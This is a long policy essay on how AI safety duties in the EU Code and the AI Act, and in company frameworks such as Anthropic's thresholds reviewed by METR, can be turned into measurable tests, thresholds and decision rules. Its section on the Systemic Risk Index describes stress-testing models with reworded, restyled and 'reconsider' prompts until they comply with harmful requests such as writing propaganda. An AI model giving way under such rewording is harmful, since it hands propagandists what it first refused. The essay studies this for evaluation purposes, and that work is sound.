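Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Even if Anthropic did not interfere with this review, its power to veto publication is a problem for readers, because they only see reviews that it allowed METR to publish.

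The November work shows the opposite problem. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that Amodei had promised evaluators they could publish findings without the company's editorial control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if fast progress is dangerous, but the redactions meant that readers had to trust METR for much of the reasoning, as they had previously trusted Anthropic.

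### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR's access made it possible to compare a company's public reading of a commitment with its private one. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- the company observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research;
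- the automation of research by AI could plausibly explain the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

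Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough for a difference of 0.03 to matter, so the important choice is how to treat the uncertainty. A company can say it has crossed the threshold only when it is more likely than not to be above 2, or it can say it has crossed unless it can rule that out. Anthropic's figures support "not yet" under the first standard but hardly under the second, and a cautious rule about a dangerous capability would normally be closer to the second.

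In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models covered posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, concluded from the published version that the company had already met it.

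METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then listed new definitions of two thresholds, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

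A developer may change a threshold for reasons other than avoiding it. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that many models met the literal wording of its threshold for novel weapons. By September, its system card described the threshold as the point at which a model can functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop such weapons. This wording is clearer than the earlier phrase "significant help" and may describe the danger better. But when a company revises its own threshold after models have met the old wording, it can't expect outsiders to accept the revision on trust.

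### Why companies choose the readings they do

The obvious explanation is that companies choose lenient readings out of self-interest, because a cautious reading costs money and may delay a product. If so, doubtful cases should mostly go in the company's favour. Anthropic's public "not yet" fits this pattern, and so do the high ratios in New York. OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in its biology tests doesn't, because it made extra safeguards more likely. A few well-known cases can't show whether the explanation is right, since critics and companies both choose the ones that suit them. To test it, a regulator would need a complete list of doubtful calls across several companies, including the alternatives each company rejected.

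Competition produces similar behaviour for a different reason. A company may want to test for three months but fear that a rival will release a model in the meantime. We would expect such a company to test more carefully once a common rule binds its rivals too, whereas a company that simply prefers lower costs would resist the rule or do the minimum under it. Amodei asks governments to impose embedded evaluators on other frontier developers. That is consistent with wanting to escape a race, but a company that has already paid for evaluators also gains if its rivals have to pay. Changes in testing now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act would be better evidence than anything companies say about the rules they want.

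Companies may also adopt the outward signs of a duty without much changing what they do, which researchers call symbolic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of American employers and civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so many created special offices and written rules. These showed attention to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. An AI developer could similarly write a safety framework, appoint a risk officer and publish a long report without any of them ever affecting a release.

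The White House scores cannot establish symbolic compliance, because Wang and colleagues could only score what companies published. Companies did best on publishing and worst on internal measures such as security, which fits symbolic compliance, but the method would produce the same pattern if every company had superb security and kept quiet about it. Somebody has to look inside the company to find out whether a bad test result has ever led it to delay a model, add a safeguard or stop a release. Embedded evaluators could do this if they can publish what they find.

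Finally, companies and their critics may honestly disagree. If so, people with no stake in the result should also disagree when they see the same evidence. This has some support. Wang's two scorers differed on almost a quarter of their judgements, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides very uncertain. Honest disagreement explains why Anthropic and METR could reach different views on the threshold, but it explains less well why Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than its private one.

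### Can varied practice teach regulators anything?

This variety may be useful when nobody knows the best test, because companies can try different ones and a regulator can later turn the best into a rule. This is a large part of the case for flexible wording. Stelling and colleagues' collection shows how this might work, since drafters can use it to see which companies already do something like a proposed measure.

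In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how good practice can spread between companies through what he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then "become much more interested" in it, he writes. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about. But Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and his account would be more convincing with dates showing that rivals adopted a practice after losing staff over it.

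Regulators can learn from developers' different interpretations only if they can compare the results. Suppose one developer allows 12 attempts at a hacking task and another allows 50. If both publish the success rate for each attempt, a regulator can work out how much the extra attempts matter and choose a number for all developers. If they publish only "below threshold", the regulator learns nothing from the difference. Confidentiality makes this harder, but companies could give regulators details that they withhold from competitors.

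New York collected very little of this kind of knowledge. After its law took effect, employers decided for themselves whether their software "substantially" assisted human judgement, and the city could have learned from those decisions where its definition was unclear. A short statement from each employer, naming the tool and explaining why it was out of scope, would have been enough to start with.

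## How can a principle be turned into a measurable procedure?

New York had a precise formula for bias in hiring software, but employers decided whether to apply it and the law set no failing score. A working procedure has to settle more than the formula. For the engineer with a new model, the general method has six steps:

1. Define the property that matters.
2. Choose indicators, which are things somebody can observe and count.
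3. Design the test.
4. Set a threshold.
5. State the decision rule, including what happens when the result is uncertain.
6. Plan when and how to revise all of this.

### Where the method comes from

Design researchers worked on this problem long before the AI Act. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a three-level hierarchy. Values are general statements of what is desirable, norms define what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements are specific enough to implement or check.

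A value can have several meanings, so the designer has to choose one before working down the hierarchy. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app that should protect privacy:

- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while.
- If privacy means control, users should decide who sees their data and be able to change their minds.
- If privacy means that information goes only where people find it fitting, the app needs rules about who may receive what. Most people would share medical data with their doctor but not with their employer.

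An app built for one of these meanings could fail a test written for another. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the EU farming-technology project IoF2020, applies the hierarchy to autonomy. Its norms include not manipulating users' decisions, and its design requirements include showing users their options. The guide notes that the relationship between the levels "is not deductive", so a designer can't simply deduce the requirements from the value.

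The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) puts more emphasis on measurement. Its model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). A criterion is a condition for fulfilling the value, an indicator helps check whether the condition is met, and an observable is what somebody records. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that published the report, the group proposed a label that would grade AI systems separately on six values, including transparency, privacy and justice, instead of giving a single yes or no.

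A buyer learns more from grades than from a seal of approval, but the grades don't determine which one is good enough. According to Adra's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a later technical standard based on the model defines no minimum requirements, though companies, users or governments can set their own. The engineer therefore still needs a threshold and a decision rule.

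### A test for harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. The table shows how the engineer might turn that requirement into a procedure. All the details and numbers are invented.

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Property | The model manipulates people if it leads them to believe something false |
| Indicator | The share of people who believe a particular false claim a week later |
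| Test | 2,000 adults, split at random. Half talk with a model instructed to promote the claim, and half talk with it about something else |
| Threshold | At most 5 percentage points more false belief than in the control group |
| Decision rule | The company withholds the model unless it can show that the difference is below the threshold |
| Revision | Once a year, and whenever the company adds a feature such as voice |

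The definition in the first row excludes many effects a model could have, such as frightening people into a decision without telling them anything false, or flattering a lonely user into spending money. The engineer could measure those effects too, but each would need its own indicator. The Code's definition also concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, and a trial with ordinary adults reveals little about ministers or generals.

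The choice of control group matters just as much. Suppose 38% of the people who talked with the model end up believing the claim, compared with 30% of the control group, a difference of 8 points. But if 35% of people who read a leaflet by a human propagandist end up believing it, the model adds only 3 points to what a campaign could already achieve, and the engineer might conclude that the model is below the limit.

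Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide the total increase. If every new model is 2 points more persuasive than the last, each passes a 5-point limit, but after five models the total increase is 10 points. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize most of the companies' safety frameworks for comparing new models with existing AI, because this can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

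Few of the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks were as specific as the one in the table. Jackson and colleagues found that many depended on words such as "meaningful" or "material", though a few used numbers. Magic, a company that makes coding models, used a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Meta referred to software flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. In 2023 OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but it later dropped the figure for reasons Jackson and colleagues couldn't establish.

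### When the same result is both a pass and a fail

The trial's 8-point difference is an estimate, and another 2,000 people would probably give a slightly different figure. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error, which measures this chance variation, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 3.9 to 12.1 points. The limit of 5 lies inside it, so, as in the laboratory trial with novices, the outcome depends on who has to prove what:

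- If the developer must show that the model is safe, the whole interval has to be below 5. The upper end is 12.1, so the model fails.
- If a regulator must show that the model is unsafe, the whole interval has to be above 5. The lower end is 3.9, so the model passes.

In a trial of this size, the outcome for any measured difference between roughly 1 and 9 points depends on where the burden of proof lies. A company could publish its indicator, test and threshold without making that choice, which is the most important one. The Code lets a developer proceed only if the risk is acceptable, which seems closer to requiring proof of safety, but it doesn't specify how certain the developer has to be.

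A larger trial would narrow the interval. If the difference were still 8 points with about 1,900 people in each group, the interval would lie entirely above 5 and the model would fail under both rules. Showing that a model is safe can take far more people. If the measured difference were 4 points, the company would need nearly 17,000 people in each group to bring the upper end below 5. A strict rule therefore favours companies that can afford large trials and gives them a reason to run one.

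### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to benchmarks

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to carry out the early steps for the whole AI Act. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, searched the legal text for requirements on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and expressed these as properties that researchers already study. They then looked for a benchmark for each property. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that helped to build the framework, counts 27 benchmarks in the free software. Some of the results of this translation were:

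| Principle | Technical requirement | What the software tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Nothing |
| Robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability | Whether misspellings or rewording affect the model's accuracy, among other things |
| Robustness and safety | Corrigibility (whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome) | Nothing, for lack of a clear definition or benchmark |
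| Transparency | Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Transparency | Disclosure that it is an AI | Whether it denies being human in 74 short scenarios |
| Transparency | Explainability | Nothing, for lack of adequate tools |

The first row, human agency, matters most for manipulation. This principle says that AI should respect "human dignity and personal autonomy". Guldimann and colleagues judged that it concerned society and whole systems, and so placed no technical requirement on the model itself. Their reading is defensible, but a developer who relied on this software would never test for the loss of autonomy that manipulation involves.

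Guldimann and colleagues test interpretability by measuring calibration, which is a different property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. This is useful to know, but a weather forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to explain their forecasts. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses parts of interpretability, and say they chose it because better methods didn't yet work on large models.

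The software gave scores from 0 to 1 to 12 models that are now mainly of historical interest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. All the models got a perfect score for protecting personal data because the available tests couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. The tests were too weak to establish whether the models protected personal data.

COMPL-AI combines its scores by taking a simple average, on the grounds that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But equal weights are still a kind of ranking, because they let a good result on one principle make up for a bad result on another. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.40 for robustness and safety, 0.98 for social and environmental well-being, and 0.72 overall. COMPL-AI has no pass mark and is meant for self-assessment, not as a legal test.

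One of Van de Poel's strategies for conflicting values avoids such trade-offs by setting a minimum for each value and rejecting any design that falls below one. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports eight separate grades and allows a weighted total only if the evaluators declare the weights before scoring. It also uses vetoes. For example, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets the lowest safety grade, however well it does otherwise. The veto stops a high average from hiding a serious failure, but somebody still had to choose the 20% threshold. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in real deployments.

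### The Systemic Risk Index: averages and worst cases

The Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, covers the Code's four compulsory risks, including manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. They linked each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to one of the four risks, because the legal categories are much broader than what a benchmark measures.

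Each model first answers the original item. This answer doesn't count towards the score, since the model may have seen the public item in training. The model then faces several altered versions:

- the same request in different words;
- the request in a more formal or more casual style;
- the request in a different form, such as "How would one do this?";
- a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer;
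- a longer invented scenario, with a job for the model, background documents and some pressure to comply.

A higher score means safer behaviour. The average score gives half its weight to the scenario and half to the four smaller changes combined. The worst-case score uses only the model's lowest result on each item. Suppose a refusal scores 100 and compliance 0, and a model refuses to write propaganda in every version except the one where the user asks it to reconsider. Its average for that item is 87.5 and its worst case is 0.

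Across the 18 models, scores were between 14.8 and 36.6 points lower under the worst-case rule. The rule also separated models that looked alike.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

The last two models have nearly the same average score, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 13 points. Someone worried about a determined propagandist would look at the worst case, because such a user can keep rewording a request until the model complies. The average is more informative about ordinary users, who mostly ask once.

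However, part of the drop would occur even if the model had no particular weakness to rewording. A model that fails at random in 5% of cases has an average score of 95. Its chance of failing at least one of five versions of an item is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so its worst-case score is about 77, which is 18 points lower. Adding more versions would make the drop larger. A worst-case threshold therefore means little unless the procedure also specifies the number of attempts.

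Users of the dashboard can also count a model's general capability against it. With *s* as the safety score, *c* as a capability score and *w* as a weight from 0 to 1, the formula is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, while another has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20. The first model leads by 80 to 60 when *w* is 0, but the second leads by about 69 to 57 when *w* is 0.5. Since the test results are the same in both cases, the ranking depends on how dangerous the user thinks capability is in itself.

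The Index is weakest on manipulation. A human rater compared 96 of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was 67% for manipulation and only half for rewordings and changes of style, though these figures rest on just 24 and 16 items. If a small change in wording makes a manipulative request harmless, or a harmless one manipulative, a lower score may reflect the change in what was asked.

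The Index and the engineer's trial also measure different things. One item in the Index is a request to create an AI that produces propaganda against feminist movements. The score depends on how the model responds, not on whether the propaganda would persuade anyone. The trial measures persuasion but not whether the model would normally agree to help. A developer needs both results, because a model may be fairly harmless if it agrees to help but isn't persuasive, or if it could persuade people but always refuses.

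Emmerson and colleagues don't present the scores as proof of safety or legal compliance. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Estimating how many people a model would mislead

A limit of 5 points in a trial is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model would do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want to set thresholds for the harm itself. They first build scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The number of combinations grows quickly (560 in their cybersecurity example), so they keep only those that are plausible and representative. They then estimate the risk without AI, estimate how AI changes each part of the scenario, and combine the parts.

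Here is the method applied to political manipulation, again with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With the model | Plausible range with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 10 | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Chance that a campaign gets past the platforms' defences | 50% | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| People reached by each successful campaign | 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 to 500,000 |
| Share of those people misled | 5% | 8% | 4% to 12% |
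| **People misled per year** | **2,500** | **40,000** | **1,200 to 840,000** |

Most of the increase comes from reach, which grows tenfold, while persuasiveness grows by only 60%. The engineer's trial measured only persuasiveness, so it would have missed most of the danger from a model that was no more persuasive than a human but could talk to ten times as many people.

The range in the bottom row comes from multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together. This overstates the uncertainty, since the extremes are unlikely to coincide. Murray and colleagues instead use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor and multiplies the values together, thousands of times. This produces statements such as "there is a 10% chance that campaigns using this model will mislead more than 200,000 people in a year", which a company can compare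 with a limit.

Getting the values is the difficult part. Murray and colleagues choose a relevant benchmark for each factor, pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and ask experts what the factor's value would be if each task were the hardest a model could do. The experts give a best guess and a range, using a version of the Delphi method. The company can later look up a new model's benchmark result without asking the experts again. Murray and colleagues also experiment with language models as additional estimators.

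They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. According to a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the study that estimated the effect of AI involved nine cybersecurity experts and covered a single scenario. In another check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it is much weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

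Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover harmful manipulation too, but several of the inputs it needs are missing for manipulation. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that manipulation has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the steps in a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues also exclude diffuse harms that build up through a long chain of effects. Their method could therefore describe a manipulation campaign before an election, but probably not a gradual loss of trust in everything people read.

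### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues' white paper on cyber thresholds proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity's probability depends on the quantities whose arrows point to it. When new evidence arrives, the network recalculates all the probabilities. The paper's case study is phishing, but the approach is also easy to illustrate with manipulation.

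Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is highly persuasive. If it is, they expect a 90% chance that the trial will measure a difference above 5 points, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. The trial then measures 8 points. The chance that the model is highly persuasive becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The harm also depends on the platforms' defences, which the experts think have a 70% chance of working. They estimate the chance that somebody uses the model to mislead more than 100,000 people within a year as follows:

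| | Defences work | Defences fail |
|---|---|---|
| Highly persuasive model | 5% | 30% |
| Less persuasive model | 1% | 5% |

The overall chance of this outcome is 4.3% before the trial and 9.3% after it. If the company has set its limit at 5%, the model goes from acceptable to unacceptable. The network can also show what might fix the problem. If the platforms raised the chance that their defences work to 95%, the overall chance would fall to 4.7%, just below the limit.

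This small network still has a simple cut-off, so it treats a trial result of 5.1 points the same as one of 8. If the experts gave probabilities for several ranges of results, a result of 5.1 could raise the estimate less than a result of 8 would. Jackson and colleagues also suggest varying the inputs to find out which safeguards would reduce the risk most.

The network can need many probabilities, though. Two yes-or-no influences require four, as in the table, but ten require 1,024. The workshop report adds that standard networks can't contain loops. This makes it hard for them to represent a contest in which platforms improve their defences after each campaign and the campaigners adapt.

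Since there are no past AI catastrophes to check the networks against, Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as whether the arrows match known methods of attack and whether the network would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. The workshop report recommends building several models with different assumptions. One model may estimate that a campaign would mislead 10,000 people and another 100,000, but if better detection of fake accounts helps more than warning labels in both models, a company has a reasonable basis for choosing detection.

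### Will developers just improve the score?

People who are given a target have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way they can, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the company learns that the trial counts false beliefs, it could train the model to avoid false statements and mislead with carefully selected true ones, or to be cautious about the few claims that testers tend to use. The measured difference might then fall from 8 points to 3 while a real campaign remained just as effective.

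The usual replies are to make the test harder to predict and to use more than one measure. The engineer could draw new claims for each trial, keep them secret until the trial ends, and also measure whether people change what they do. The Index changes the wording of public items for a similar reason. Raza and colleagues measure contamination, the overlap between a test and a model's training data, and would discard a benchmark that scored 0.40 or higher.

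But secrecy conflicts with openness. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and data so that others can check and correct the Index, but a developer can also use them to train a model for the test. One compromise is to publish the method and old items while an independent body keeps the current items secret. This works better for a bank of questions than for a method, because a developer that knows the trial measures false beliefs can still optimise against false beliefs in general.

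Developers can also game vague duties by choosing a favourable interpretation after seeing the results. A fixed test makes some of this gaming visible. A numerical target is therefore easiest to justify when someone watches for signs that it has stopped working, such as trial scores that improve while reports of manipulation do not fall.

### Will the procedure lose most of the principle?

Another objection is that people keep the parts of a principle that they can measure and forget the rest. Moats's *The Narrowing of Values* describes how this happened at a Finnish start-up that worked on AI ethics with the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The company began with many principles, including fairness and transparency. It came to see transparency as the one that made the others possible, and decided to achieve it with a public register of the AI systems that the cities used. Developers would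 report possible risks and other details in the register, so by the end transparency had come to mean self-reporting.

Moats doesn't blame bad faith. The start-up consulted developers, city governments and members of the public, and there were practical limits to what anyone could force companies to disclose. Each decision was fairly sensible, but a resident who wanted to know whether a system was fair got a description written by the people who built it.

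The engineer's test narrows the meaning of manipulation in the same way. The EU Code covers distorted beliefs and behaviour, but the test measures only one false belief after one conversation. A company could then report that its model "passed the manipulation test", and the public might reasonably think the test also covered emotional pressure.

Moats accepts that some narrowing is inevitable, because nobody can do everything a principle might suggest. He proposes asking how easily the narrowing can be reversed and whether it changes in response to outsiders' complaints. For the trial, the company could publish a list of the kinds of manipulation it left out and agree in advance what evidence would lead it to add one of them. If a consumer group showed that users were spending money under pressure from a chatbot, the next version of the test would have to measure spending.

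Van de Poel's hierarchy helps with this because people can also read it from the bottom up, asking what each requirement is for. The 5-point limit is there to prevent false beliefs, because people should be able to make up their own minds. A reviewer who traces the limit back to that reason will notice that a model can undermine people's judgement without telling them anything false. Van de Poel also expects the values themselves to change. For example, Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel watched even when it wasn't recording, so designers had to consider more than data privacy.

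### Is the threshold just an opinion with a number attached?

The limit of 5 points doesn't follow from the trial. If a campaign talks to 200,000 voters, 5 points means 10,000 people misled, which could be enough to decide a close election. Someone most concerned about elections might want a limit of 1 point, while someone worried about losing a useful model might accept 10. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

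Supporters of quantitative models largely accept that measurement alone can't determine which risks are intolerable. Jackson and colleagues write that even with precise measurements, defining intolerable risk is "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They add that most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks haven't chosen the risk, and that public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards. The company calculating the risk therefore can't assume that people accept it because they haven't objected.

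The best reply is that vague wording involves the same judgement but makes it harder to challenge. A company that promises to prevent "significant" manipulation has also decided how much is tolerable, but nobody can tell what it decided. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That number is also a judgement about acceptable danger, but engineers can design to it and critics can argue that it should be lower.

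Numbers can also make a weak judgement look scientific. The 9.3% from the Bayesian network looks like a measurement, but it came from eight guesses and one trial. Reporting the range and source of each input reduces this problem, as does testing whether other plausible values would change the decision. If they would, the company should say that its decision depends on a guess.

People can agree on a threshold without agreeing on values. Van de Poel borrows the idea of an overlapping consensus from the philosopher John Rawls. One person may want to limit manipulation because it violates autonomy and another because it damages elections, but both may accept 5 points as a reasonable limit.

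## Who should write the missing procedures?

Even when people with different values agree on a limit, someone has to write the limit, the test and the decision rule into a text that every developer uses. Six kinds of body could do this. The body chosen needs knowledge of models and risks, independence from the companies, enough speed to keep up with new models, and legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have good reason to accept the result. The ratings in the table are rough.

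| Body | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Experts from many firms and fields | Companies can dominate committees | Slow | Open procedures and a search for consensus |
| Regulators, such as the AI Office | Limited, but they can demand information | Fairly high | Quick to ask questions, slow to rule | A mandate from elected lawmakers |
| Public AI institutes | High | They may need the companies' permission to test | Fast | Part of government, but with no power to bind anyone |
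| Industry groups | Highest on their own models | Low | Fast | Weak |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | High for some risks | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Fast | Little of their own |
| Courts | Low on technical questions | High | Slow, and usually after the harm | High |

Industry groups are fast partly because they consult fewer people. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe how small groups of private firms emerged around the 1980s as an alternative to traditional standards bodies. These groups worked faster by skipping wider deliberation and serving a narrower set of interests.

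No body does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. Scientists and evaluators can design a laboratory task for a virology test, since that mainly takes knowledge. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should decide what score is too high, because that decision takes legitimacy.

### How late standards postponed part of the AI Act

The EU relied on standards bodies for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that judges whether somebody can afford a loan. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards for these rules. The final Act did not appear until July 2024, so for the first year the committees were preparing standards for a law that could still change.

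According to the European Parliament, the committees missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay that September and stressed that the standards had to be ready. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. Under the proposal, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the duties would have started some time after the standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring.

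Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Systems that form part of products with their own EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028.

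The preamble's two main reasons for the delay are the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and that member states were late in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers thought that keeping the original date would endanger the rules' effective application and raise companies' costs. The late common specifications were themselves a fallback, as the Commission can adopt these requirements itself when the standards bodies don't produce standards.

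The fixed dates are better than the Commission's plan because, if slower standards had meant later duties, companies with experts on the committees would have had a reason to let the work go slowly. The duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. But Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which faster standards wouldn't fix.

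The EU gave developers of the most powerful models no extra time, even though the Commission hasn't requested a standard for general-purpose models. The Commission could enforce these developers' duties from 2 August 2026, whereas a bank that scores borrowers got 16 extra months because the standards were missing. One likely reason for the difference is the Code, which the Commission presents as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. But the Code has no pass marks, so a developer can still be unsure what the Commission will accept.

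### NIST and three bills in Congress

In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described the new body as "pro-innovation". Evaluations remained central to its work. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the following month, treated evaluation as a way for the country to lead in AI governance.

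NIST's guidance is mostly voluntary. Abdu and Jacobs cite the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who finds NIST's work towards AI standards ill-suited to such a fragmented industry. The change of name also shows that a new government can change a public institute's priorities without changing any law, which makes it harder for developers to rely on the institute's tests for long.

Congress could create a regulator to oversee such tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but their other requirements differ.

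| Proposal | Main difference | Who would decide what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Largely the developer, until the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | An advanced model needs approval before release | The regulator, before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | The regulator, with courts deciding some cases after harm |

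The last column is an inference from the bills' main features. The MONITOR Act would put the most pressure on a regulator to write a procedure, because a regulator that has to approve every advanced model will need some idea of what counts as passing. It could still decide case by case, and then developers would have to guess its standard from earlier decisions. The SAFE AI Act would give officials the closest view of how companies test and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace developers would release several models in that time.

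None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to pass a federal evaluation and also comply with California law, under which it writes its own safety framework.

### Three tests for the state of the art

The EU Code requires state-of-the-art model evaluations and risk modelling but does not specify who decides what qualifies. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer. The memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and The Future Society, a non-profit. Experts discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

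Because the state of the art has to go beyond the best practice that developers accept, Eder and colleagues conclude that developers can't settle it among themselves. Anyone may advance it, including a university or a charity, if the claim holds up under peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts. A method would then have to pass three tests:

- **Availability:** developers can actually adopt it, and it isn't just an aspiration. The inventor may keep some details private if publishing them would be dangerous or spoil the method.
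- **Proportionality:** it offers the best protection for the burden it imposes. If a risk is high or uncertain, precaution can justify a more demanding method.
- **Verifiability:** independent people can check the claims made for it, which requires clear documentation and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

Suppose a university claims that an eight-week laboratory trial with novices is better than a virology quiz. The trial is available if developers can hire a suitable laboratory, and verifiable if a second laboratory can repeat it. Proportionality is harder to judge, because the trial is more informative but much more expensive. Somebody has to decide how much the extra information is worth, as with the three hacking tests that Mougan and colleagues compared.

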